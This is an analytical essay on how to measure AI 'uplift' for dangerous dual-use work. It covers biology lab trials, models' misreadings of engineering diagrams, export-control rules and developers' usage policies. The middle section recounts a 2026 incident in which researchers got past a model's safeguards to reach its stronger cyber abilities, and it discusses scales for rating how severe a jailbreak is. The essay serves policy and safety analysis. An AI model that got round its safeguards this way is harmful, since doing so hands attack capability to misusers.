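Tests on paper or on a computer are cheaper than tests in a workshop or laboratory, and they tend to show more uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' odds of a correct answer about fourfold (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which novices with and without AI scored about the same.

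The largest published laboratory trial found much less. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. A random half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed. Staff judged the results without knowing which group had produced them.

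Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates. The three core tasks were cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself | 18% | 12% |
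| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed all the core tasks, so one or two lucky participants could have changed which group did better. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have lowered the chance of success somewhat or raised it substantially, but a much larger effect is unlikely. People with AI also got further, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

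The trial was less sensitive than its designers had planned. They expected 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but at the actual rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the result does not show that the models were useless. Participants' views were mixed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what careful handling looks like.

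The figures also show a limit of the five-step example. Multiplying the average success rates for the three core tasks predicts that about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the internet group would finish all three, but 5% and 7% did. People who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at another, partly because they had to pass cell culture before starting virus production, and probably also because some people were better at all the tasks. A developer that multiplied average rates would therefore underestimate what the most able users can do.

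*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) gave a different explanation for part of the trial's result, which had at first seemed to support the idea that tacit knowledge holds novices back. The team, from RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for DNA assembly, the original analysis had counted 56 as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four chose the right pieces but the wrong method. Of the 29 who had both right, 12 (41%) succeeded.

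Those 29 may have been unusually capable, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice. But choosing the pieces required only work on paper, which a model could have done, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. The trial is therefore good evidence about mid-2025 models but weak evidence about current ones.

Other laboratory evidence is more limited or less fully described. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done such work, but it was too small to support firm conclusions. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the AI Security Institute found that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write workable protocols for recreating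 a virus as those using the internet alone. The institute also found that models were better than PhD-level experts at helping people troubleshoot experiments, which is the kind of help the user with the leaking seal wanted.

Uplift on a task also differs from an increase in harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what would follow if a future version of the trial found a fivefold effect. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, since causing one also takes intent, materials and the ability to avoid being caught.

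### From biology to engineering

None of these trials asked anyone to build a machine from a drawing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from the biology results that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. If the same is true of engineering, a model's effect will depend on how much of a project someone can do on a computer, and that share is often large. An engineer can calculate the pump's dimensions, model its parts and prepare the files for a machine tool on a computer, then pay a workshop to make the parts, as Iraq did with its centrifuge components.

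Feedback also differs. Cells may die days after a mistake for reasons a beginner cannot see, whereas a badly finished seal leaks within minutes and the builder can describe the leak to a model. Troubleshooting by chat should therefore work better for the builder. But a ruined casting costs more than a ruined dish of cells, so the builder may get fewer tries, and some machines fail in ways that injure the person testing them. The biology trials give some reason to expect that models help more with planning than with making, but they do not provide a figure that a developer could apply to diagrams.

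### How well models read diagrams

A model can explain a drawing only as well as it can read it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and those five models answered all four variants correctly four times each in an average of 86% of the groups.

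Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). The pictures were mostly of everyday things, but reading a diagram requires the same skills. Tracing a pipe across a crowded sheet requires following a path, and checking a flange requires counting its bolt holes. Extra reasoning helped little on visual questions. Moving one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, from low to high effort raised its consistency on them by only 3 percentage points, compared with 42 on mathematical and rule-following questions.

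Some models have nearly closed this gap. The most consistent, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 90% of the groups of visual questions, while Claude Fable 5.2 passed 62%. Some models may therefore misread a user's drawing much more often than other models do.

Benchmarks built from real engineering diagrams suggest that models find items on a sheet more easily than they understand how those items relate. In *Enginuity* (2026), which used figures from US military service manuals, leading models located 61% to 87% of the labeled components but scored only 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5 on experts' questions that required reasoning about the diagram. *MechVQA* (2026), which contains 3,300 mechanical drawings, reports that misread characters are not the main cause of failure. A model also has to match features across views and apply drafting standards. *LED-BENCH* (2026) explains that on large sheets, a model may have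 to combine evidence from several distant regions.

Connections are the hardest part of a circuit schematic for AI models to read. In one example from *Towards Reliable AI-Assisted Analog Design* (2026), the older model GPT-4o counted all 11 transistors in a circuit correctly but misidentified several of their types and attached two inputs to the wrong terminals. *MMCircuitEval* (2025) found that most types of model did 2.2% to 13.5% worse on circuit questions with images than on text-only ones, although OpenAI's GPT models did better with images. Specialized training helps, and in *Circuit-MLLM* (2026) a system built for schematics had an average score 25% higher than that of GPT-5.1, a general model from late 2025.

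How well a model reads a piping diagram depends on how the user prompts it. In two industrial cases, *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (2026) got better results by having models first extract the equipment labels and then work out the connections, instead of doing everything from one prompt. The gain was largest for the connections. Telling the models about the process and the rules of chemical plant design improved the results further, so a knowledgeable user can get a better reading than a novice from the same diagram.

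Newer models have already replaced many of the ones in these benchmarks, so readers should treat the scores as a minimum. The scores are still useful for deciding what to test. A developer that measured only whether its model could name components would overestimate how well the model can explain a circuit.

### Confident misreadings

A model that misreads a drawing rarely warns the user. Kelly and colleagues found that the models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of wrong attempts. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so hedging may not be a reliable sign of error. In 40% of the failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, which is harder to notice than an absurd answer.

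One such error can outweigh good advice on every other step. The beginner had a 60% chance at each of the five steps, and so about an 8% chance of building a working pump. If a model raises four of those chances to 90% but misreads the 0.3-millimeter gap around the impeller as 0.03, cutting the chance at the fifth step to 10%, the overall chance falls to 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 6.6%.

The error can also hurt someone. If a model misidentifies the valve that isolates a pump on a piping diagram, a maintenance worker may open the pump's casing while it is still under pressure. This can happen to an honest user in an ordinary factory, so a developer has reasons unrelated to weapons to improve how well its model reads diagrams.

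A developer also cannot treat a model's misreadings of diagrams as a safeguard. A skilled user will catch many of them, and anyone can type in the dimensions instead of relying on the model to read them. A new model that reads diagrams more accurately also removes this protection, even if nobody decided to remove it, so the developer has to measure uplift again.

### A trial of diagram explanation

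To find out what explanations add, researchers could give everyone in a trial the same production and assembly drawings for an uncontrolled machine, such as the farm pump, and the use of a workshop. They could recruit both beginners and trained machinists, and randomly assign the people at each skill level to one of four groups:

- The internet without AI.
- The internet and a model that explains only symbols and general principles.
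- The internet and a model that also plans the manufacture and diagnoses faults.
- The internet and a freely available open-weight model.

Comparing the second group with the third would be most useful to a developer, because it would show how much of the uplift comes from help that a stricter rule would remove. The fourth group would show what people could get elsewhere.

Judges who did not know which group had built each pump would run it and measure its pressure and leakage. The researchers could also put a known error in one drawing and record who found it. They should keep the builders' notes and their conversations with the models, since Rodriguez and colleagues used such records to separate wrong choices from failures in the lab work. Wrong advice about drawings should be easy to identify because the pump's designer can supply every correct dimension and connection in advance.

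A trial that measured only the finished pump would need many participants. In the example, improving one step raises the share of people who complete the pump from 8% to 12%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, researchers would need roughly 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that rise, almost 12 times as many people in total as the whole Active Site trial. They would need about 30 in each group to detect the rise from 60% to 90% at the step itself, so a trial of single explanations should measure each step as well as the finished pump.

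In a trial, a farm pump is only a proxy for a rocket pump. Researchers can choose parts that need similar skills, such as holding a tight tolerance or balancing a rotor, but critics can always argue that the real part is harder. Using a controlled drawing would answer that objection, but it would also bring the trial under the export rules.

### Export rules as an obstacle to testing

Safety tests can involve transfers that export law restricts. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes this problem for tests of whether models can help make biological weapons. Many of the best specialists are not Americans. An American tester who sends controlled results to a British colleague in California makes a deemed export. Sharing the prompts, the model's answers or ideas for fixing what the testers find could also be a deemed export.

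A license can take a month or more, but companies often want to finish testing in weeks. They can delay the release, exclude foreign experts or risk a violation. The EAR require no license for many transfers of biological technology to nationals of Australia Group countries, but the ITAR have few exemptions that would help. Both agencies can approve repeated transfers over several years. It is also somewhat unclear whether an American who gets a model to describe steps toward a weapon has "supported" a weapons program. Bloomfield and colleagues think this should not count as support, but they want BIS to confirm it.

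They do not give an example of a test that the rules stopped. Their main evidence of the problem is an October 2025 submission to the White House in which OpenAI called export controls a roadblock to safety testing and asked for general authorizations. They also accept that the rules can encourage testing, since a company that may be liable for its model's answers has a reason to check them.

They propose official guidance, faster licensing and a narrow exemption for approved organizations. The exemption could be limited to testers from low-risk countries and require screening, records and audits. They want the government to deal with chemical, radiological and nuclear tests at the same time. Their proposal does not mention conventional weapons. A company that wanted a Canadian engineer to check its model's explanation of an unpublished military pump drawing might therefore still have to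 apply to the State Department first.

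## Disputes over what counts as uplift

Measuring uplift requires choosing a baseline, and people can choose very different ones. In June 2026, a disagreement over the baseline between Anthropic and the US government kept two of the world's most capable AI models offline for almost three weeks. The dispute concerned software, but the task was similar to explaining an engineering drawing, because a model had read something that people had made and pointed out what was wrong with it.

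### The shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a program for defending software against attack. Officials had worried about the Mythos models since April, when an earlier version proved able to find unknown security flaws in software and link them into complete attacks.

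Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

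At about 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The company did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received the Commerce Department's order barring foreign access. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had cut off access for everyone. According to a US official cited in *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick when he realized the order would cut off everyone, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

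Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to negotiate. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on June 26 the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For a few days, selected companies could use the version with fewer safeguards, but the public could not use Fable 5, which had more. Officials seem to have cared at least as much about who had the model as about what it could do. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

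### Recklessness or no added uplift

Officials complained about both the flaw and Anthropic's response to it. In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company's attitude had led to the controls. Officials also said Amazon and the other companies had found a workaround that gave users the full cyber abilities of the stronger model, Mythos 5. If that was right, the safeguards that made Fable 5 fit for the public had failed, and anyone who learned the workaround had something close to Mythos 5.

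In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), another official complained that Anthropic had known someone might get past the safeguards and released the model anyway. Anthropic had said at launch that no safeguards were perfect. But it also said the government had explicitly approved the release, and a source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything.

Anthropic's defense was mostly about uplift. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the findings it had seen were either harmless or minor and gave "no Mythos-specific uplift". The model had read some code and identified a few simple, known flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without anyone bypassing their safeguards.

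The argument did not persuade the officials. One told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as threats to national security because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. This reply is compatible with Anthropic's claim about the flaws, because Anthropic was comparing the answers in Amazon's report with those other models could give, while the officials were comparing the whole model behind the safeguards with other whole models. Anthropic itself said that Mythos 5 was ahead of all other models overall.

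The right comparison depends on how much more the same workaround could have extracted. Anthropic's comparison was the relevant one if the workaround could produce only the answers in the report, since an attacker could have got those elsewhere. But if it could also give access to the stronger model's other abilities, a few harmless answers would be little evidence that the workaround was safe.

### The evidence from each side

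Anthropic tested its claim by giving the same work to other models. It reported that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, and it named eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

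A small model's success is fairly strong evidence that the answers in Amazon's report didn't require Mythos-level ability. But the announcement doesn't give success rates or the number of attempts each model had, so a reader can't tell whether the weaker models found the flaws reliably or only once in many tries. It is also easier to find a flaw after someone has shown where to look. The Argonne physicists had a similar advantage in the hydrogen bomb case.

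The June 12 statement described only the finding of flaws, and Anthropic's later account added the demonstration code. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said the White House seemed alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept", demonstration code that shows a flaw is real. Attackers can use such code as a blueprint, but defenders also use it to learn what they have to protect. Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. He also said that Fable 5 could not find all the security bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that Amazon did not claim it could.

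Stamos organized an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, and SC Media counted 126 signatures from the security industry. The letter called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. This claim is much broader than Anthropic's and harder to believe. Anthropic said only that the particular answers were ordinary, and it described Mythos 5 as better at this work than any other model. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the order, criticized some signers for playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat.

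Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. She also signed the letter, so she was not a neutral reviewer, but few other outsiders had seen the report.

The government said it had its own evidence. Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global, he said this kind of assessment was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. No detailed results from the government's tests appear to be public, so outsiders can't check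 whether those results went beyond the answers Anthropic had reproduced.

Accounts of CAISI's view differ. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the changes and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and had asked for more. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be stronger than any other company's and still fall short of what officials want for a model this capable. Neither account shows whether CAISI accepted the disputed claim that the answers gave no uplift.

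### The settlement

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of June 30 said the department was lifting the controls because Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks without waiting to be told, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep its word.

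For its part, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to tell the government promptly about significant safeguard failures and to supply staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic's engineers trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws when Anthropic compared them. If that comparison was sound, users with harmless requests may still get much of the help they wanted, and so may users with harmful ones, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop them.

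The settlement did not resolve the disagreement about uplift. In his announcement, quoted by Fox Business, Lutnick referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The word "now" suggests that the department thought the fixes had reduced a real risk, but Anthropic continued to say that the technique had never exposed anything beyond routine defensive work.

### Pointing out flaws in a drawing

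A model that checks the farm pump's assembly drawing works similarly to one that checks a program. It compares the parts of the design and reports conflicts, such as a motor rotation arrow that doesn't match the curve of the impeller's vanes. The equivalent of a proof of concept would be a calculation showing that the shaft will bend enough for the impeller to rub.

A developer could apply Anthropic's comparison to drawings by giving several weaker models the same drawing and question. If a freely downloadable model also notices a wrong arrow, a better model adds little by pointing it out. The developer would have to repeat the test for different kinds of diagram, because models vary more in how well they read images than in how much textbook engineering they know. For example, two models might both explain why a shaft bends, but only one might see from the drawing that this shaft is too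 thin.

Anthropic's other argument, that the work was routine defense, is harder to apply to drawings. Repairing a flaw in widely used software protects its users, and the danger comes from anyone who exploits the flaw before it is repaired. But correcting a drawing of a missile part may itself create the danger. The government objected to Hughes's advice on the Chinese rocket's fairing for this reason, and pointing out that engineers everywhere check drawings for mistakes would not have answered the objection.

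The software comparison sometimes fits a drawing closely. A user might upload a chemical plant's piping diagram and ask which single valve failure would cause the most damage. As with a flaw in code, the answer is useful for both protection and attack. The plant's safety engineer needs it, but so would a saboteur, and the drawing doesn't show which of them is asking.

### Capability gain

After the dispute, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating how serious a safeguard failure is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale scores a technique on "capability gain", or uplift, which is how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools. It also scores how many different harmful tasks the technique works on, how much effort it takes to turn the output into an attack, and how easily someone could learn the technique. The four scores add up to a severity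 level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

A capability gain score of zero ends the assessment. If a technique gives attackers nothing they could not already get, the finding counts as informational, however easy the technique is to use. The highest score goes to output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, and that would have severe consequences if misused. Output that mixes good and bad answers scores lower because an attacker needs expert judgment to tell them apart.

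Anthropic illustrates the idea with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in software that many programs use to record their activity. It imagines someone getting past a model's safeguards in December 2021, the month the flaw became public, and using the model to find it before any other tool could. That finding would have scored high because it would have given an attacker a way into a huge number of computers. If someone got a model to find the same flaw today, the capability gain would be zero, because every security scanner already detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the level changes, in Anthropic's words, "because the baseline moved".

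The uplift from explaining a drawing also depends on what is already published. Suppose only two companies knew how to finish the rings of an unusual seal, and a model explained the method to a workshop that had been trying and failing to do it for a year. The workshop might gain a great deal. If one of the companies later published the method in a maintenance manual, the same explanation would give the workshop hardly anything it could not look up.

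The scale gives more weight to help for experts than to help for novices. In the five-step pump example, a model's coaching raised a beginner's chance of success from about 8% to 59%. An assessor could still give the model's answers a low score, because an experienced pump maker might have gained nothing from them. That weighting may be reasonable in cybersecurity, where Anthropic worries most about flaws that only top specialists can find. For dangerous machines, a rule that discounted novices could miss most of the people whom a model makes more capable. The draft does leave room for novices, however. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a technique can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires.

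Anthropic uses a similar comparison for ordinary requests. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It blocks one that includes finding flaws that other widely available models could not easily find, and it often allows a lower-risk one that includes finding flaws that other tools can already find.

### A baseline that rises

If developers always compare a new model with the best model already available, the baseline rises with every release. Suppose 10% of beginners can build the farm pump using manuals and a search engine, and each new model raises that share by 5 percentage points over the previous best. After ten releases, 60% of beginners succeed. Each developer can truthfully report that its model added only 5 points, although the models together have added 50.

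A company can also raise the baseline with its own releases. Five of the eight models that Anthropic named in its comparison were its own. If it had misjudged the danger of one of those earlier models, the mistake would now count as evidence that the next model was safe. Kimi K2.7 was a better comparison in this respect because Anthropic didn't make it. People can also download it and run it themselves, so no company could withdraw it.

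An alternative is a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with books and search engines before capable AI models existed. This would reveal the 50-point rise. But a developer that used it to decide on individual requests would refuse to explain things that a dozen free models explain. This would deprive honest users of help without stopping people with bad intentions, who would switch to another model. Stamos made this argument about the shutdown, saying that losing Fable 5 hurt defenders while Chinese open models were not far behind it at analyzing security flaws.

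The current baseline is more useful for deciding whether to answer one user today, because it shows what a refusal would prevent. Only a fixed baseline can show whether AI models as a group are making dangerous projects easier. A developer could measure uplift against both. A government that saw only figures based on the current baseline would keep getting reassuring reports while ordinary people became increasingly able to build dangerous things.

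Availability is also a matter of degree. A rival's model may give the same answer but require a verified account, keep records of the conversation, or refuse nine times out of ten. Someone who wants to avoid attention might then gain something from a less strict model even though the information is identical. Anthropic's published comparison covers what the other models could do, but not how difficult or risky it would have been for an attacker to use them.

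### Who does the grading

Anthropic ran the comparison that cleared its own model, and it had a great deal of money at stake. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that a severity scale owned by the companies it rates will struggle to be credible, as it would if software makers rated their own security flaws, and it would prefer that an independent standards group run the scale. It also points out that software security teams relied on a single severity score for years and found it a poor guide to which flaws to fix first, partly because the score ignored where the software was running.

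The draft scale has one protection against a company that wants a low rating. An assessor may raise the final level above the calculated one but never lower it. This helps only if the scores used in the calculation are honest, and the score for capability gain depends on which tools the assessor chooses to compare.

Government grading also has problems. The administration had been fighting with Anthropic for months over the military's use of its models. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation, noted that officials had put no similar control on GPT-5.5, although the same technique reportedly worked on it. Officials replied that only Mythos met the threshold, but they had not published the threshold beforehand, which makes their reply less convincing.

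*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a policy research group in Washington, suggests a standing process for handling safeguard failures. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce the failures and test them on models from across the industry. They would then judge whether the results were "already-available capabilities" or something otherwise out of reach, and match the response to the danger, from fixing the flaw to cutting off public access. In June, this process would have produced a comparison by someone other than Anthropic before the order went out instead of after. Officials would still have to decide which models belong in the comparison.

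### Legal baselines

Export law has a version of the argument that others supply the same thing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign availability described* says foreign availability exists when the Secretary of Commerce finds an item "comparable in quality" to a controlled one. The item must also be "available-in-fact" to a country from a source outside the United States, in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective.

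This baseline is much narrower than Anthropic's. It would exclude GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own models because American companies make them. Of the eight models in the comparison, only Kimi K2.7 comes from abroad. The test also depends on a finding by the Secretary, so a company that is right about its foreign rivals still needs a license until officials agree. The test applies to the Commerce Department's national security controls, so a company cannot rely on it for a defense service under the ITAR.

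To use the provision for an explanation of technique D from product X, an exporter would have to show that a foreign source offers comparable technology. BIS counts an item as comparable if it has the characteristics in the control list entry and is "alike in key characteristics". The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) lists acceptable evidence, such as foreign manufacturers' catalogs, maintenance manuals, trade articles and photographs. A foreign manual that explains technique D would be good evidence. An answer from a foreign model might qualify as "other credible evidence", but the exporter would have to show that the model gives the answer correctly and reliably enough to make the American control pointless. An exporter may find nothing comparable to a diagnosis of one workshop's leaking seal, because nobody else has examined that seal.

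California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model gives expert-level help in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars in damage. The law excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). Anthropic's argument would therefore fail if it rested only on what GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could do. The restriction on sources also stops the baseline from rising just because companies release better models.

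The exclusion would cover an explanation of how a centrifuge works that follows a public encyclopedia article. It probably would not cover a model's diagnosis, based on a user's drawings, of why one particular centrifuge kept failing, since no public source would contain a similar diagnosis. Diagnosing a leaking pump seal on a conventional rocket would usually fall outside this part of the law, because a rocket is not by itself one of the listed weapons. SB 53 doesn't forbid particular answers, so the exclusion affects only what a developer has to assess and report.

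New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, dealt with severe harm that a model causes or materially enables. The governor signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. A test of material help, taken alone, includes no baseline for comparison. A model that coached someone through the drawings of a dangerous machine could have helped materially even if a patient person might have found the same advice in a library.

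The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show compliance with the AI Act, is closest to how researchers measure uplift. Under the code, developers should consider whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or significantly increases the damage they could do. Public facts can still matter under this wording if the model makes them much easier to use.

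| Test | What counts as already available | An unpublished explanation that rival models can also give |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability gain | Any widely available tool, including weaker AI models | Scores low or zero |
| Foreign availability | Comparable items from outside the United States, in sufficient quantity | Stays controlled unless officials find that foreign sources make the control ineffective |
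| SB 53 | Similar public information from a source other than a foundation model | Not excluded |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Not specified in the test of material help | Could count if the help was material |
| EU code of practice | Not specified; the test is whether barriers fall significantly | Could count if it makes a weapon much easier to build |

A developer that wants one record for all of these purposes would have to note where else an explanation is available, and whether each source is a document, an American model or a foreign model. Anthropic's comparison recorded the models. For a drawing, the developer would also need to search manuals and textbooks, because under SB 53 a single public page could matter more than eight models that give the same answer.

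## How AI developers write and enforce the line

Once a developer knows what an explanation adds and where else people could get it, the developer has to turn that knowledge into rules. AI companies put most of their rules in usage policies, behavior documents and safety frameworks. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model. A behavior document describes how the model should respond, and a safety framework lists abilities so dangerous that any model with them needs extra safeguards.

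Suppose someone asks a model to redesign a missile's fuel pump. The behavior document covers whether the model should answer, and the usage policy gives the company grounds to close the account. The safety framework largely determines whether the company has built a filter for such requests.

### Rules on weapons

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans customers from using its models to develop, produce, modify, design or test weapons. The ban covers conventional, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with targeting software, armed drones and "weapons-critical technology" such as uranium enrichment. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

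The policy also bars customers from using the models to get around licensing or export rules for acquiring or transferring weapons. This clause is much narrower than export law, because most controlled items are not weapons. If a user in Brazil asks about technique D, which takes BIS's hypothetical product X past 400 MHz, the weapons clause probably doesn't apply. The policy's general ban on breaking the law might apply, but it makes the customer responsible for complying, and the user may not break any law by asking.

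In other ways, Anthropic's policy is stricter than export law. An American in Ohio who asks for help designing a mortar to use at home raises no export question but violates the policy. The weapons clause also has no exemption for published facts. The policy does not bar defense companies from using the model, so a missile manufacturer could use it for payroll. Anthropic can also agree to different terms with some government customers.

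The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, bars them from giving detailed, actionable steps for anything illicit or likely to harm people or property (OpenAI, 2025). This includes any steps toward chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts and leave out step-by-step instructions, calculations and strategic insights that could increase the danger. A model could therefore explain how a missile's fuel pump moves liquid but should not calculate a missing impeller diameter. This applies even if the user says the question is for research or a history book.

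OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes hard rules that neither users nor the businesses that build on the models can override. Most of the document consists of defaults, such as tone and format, that users can change.

Another hard rule, closer to export control, is that OpenAI's models should operate within applicable law, which may depend on where the developer and the user are. If local law requires a model to omit something that the Model Spec would otherwise allow, the model must tell the user what type of information it left out and why. For technique D, the model would tell the Brazilian user that its answer omits a production technique because of export rules. The user would then know that the schematic contains something officials consider sensitive, and might be able to guess which part. A silent omission would reveal less, but it would give an honest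 engineer an incomplete explanation that looked complete.

### Drawings that the user uploads

The Model Spec has a separate rule for material that users supply. A model may translate, paraphrase, summarize, classify or reformat such material even if it would refuse to produce the same content from scratch. It may not go beyond what the user provided by creating or inferring missing parts, and it may not clarify or correct instructions intended for harm.

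If a user uploaded a drawing of a device that the model would refuse to design, this rule would let the model translate the labels from German or turn the parts list into a spreadsheet. The model could not work out a dimension hidden by a stain, because that would supply missing information. It also could not write a manufacturing plan or diagnose why the finished device failed, because both would add new material. If the drawing was meant for a harmful project, the model could not even point out that an arrow runs the wrong way.

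An ordinary explanation is harder to classify. OpenAI lets a model analyze a user's content, but explaining how a part works requires some physics that isn't in the drawing. The rule on dual-use information probably applies to such cases, so the model could describe the general principle but would have to stop before giving instructions or calculations.

None of this affects the farm pump. The model could have drawn that pump itself, so it may freely correct the user's drawing.

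OpenAI justifies the exception in terms of uplift. The user already has the material, and many simpler tools can translate it or check its spelling, so the model adds little risk. This is convincing for a typed page, but less so for a blurred photograph of a hand-drawn sheet. The user has the information in some sense, but a factory may not be able to build anything from it until someone turns the photograph into a clean computer-aided design file.

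The exception also fits export law poorly. The Honeywell case concerned prints alone, so a model that only reformats a controlled print for a foreign user can still transfer technical data. OpenAI has its models assume that users have the right to share what they upload, but that assumption would be wrong if the print was stolen or controlled. The exception doesn't override the rule on obeying the law, so a model could still decline if it recognized that the print was controlled.

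The ban on corrections is closer to the government's position on Hughes's advice about the Chinese rocket. But OpenAI's ban depends on what the instructions are meant for, while the ITAR's main test for a defense service depends on the item. Someone repairing a foreign army's radar may intend no harm, and OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous.

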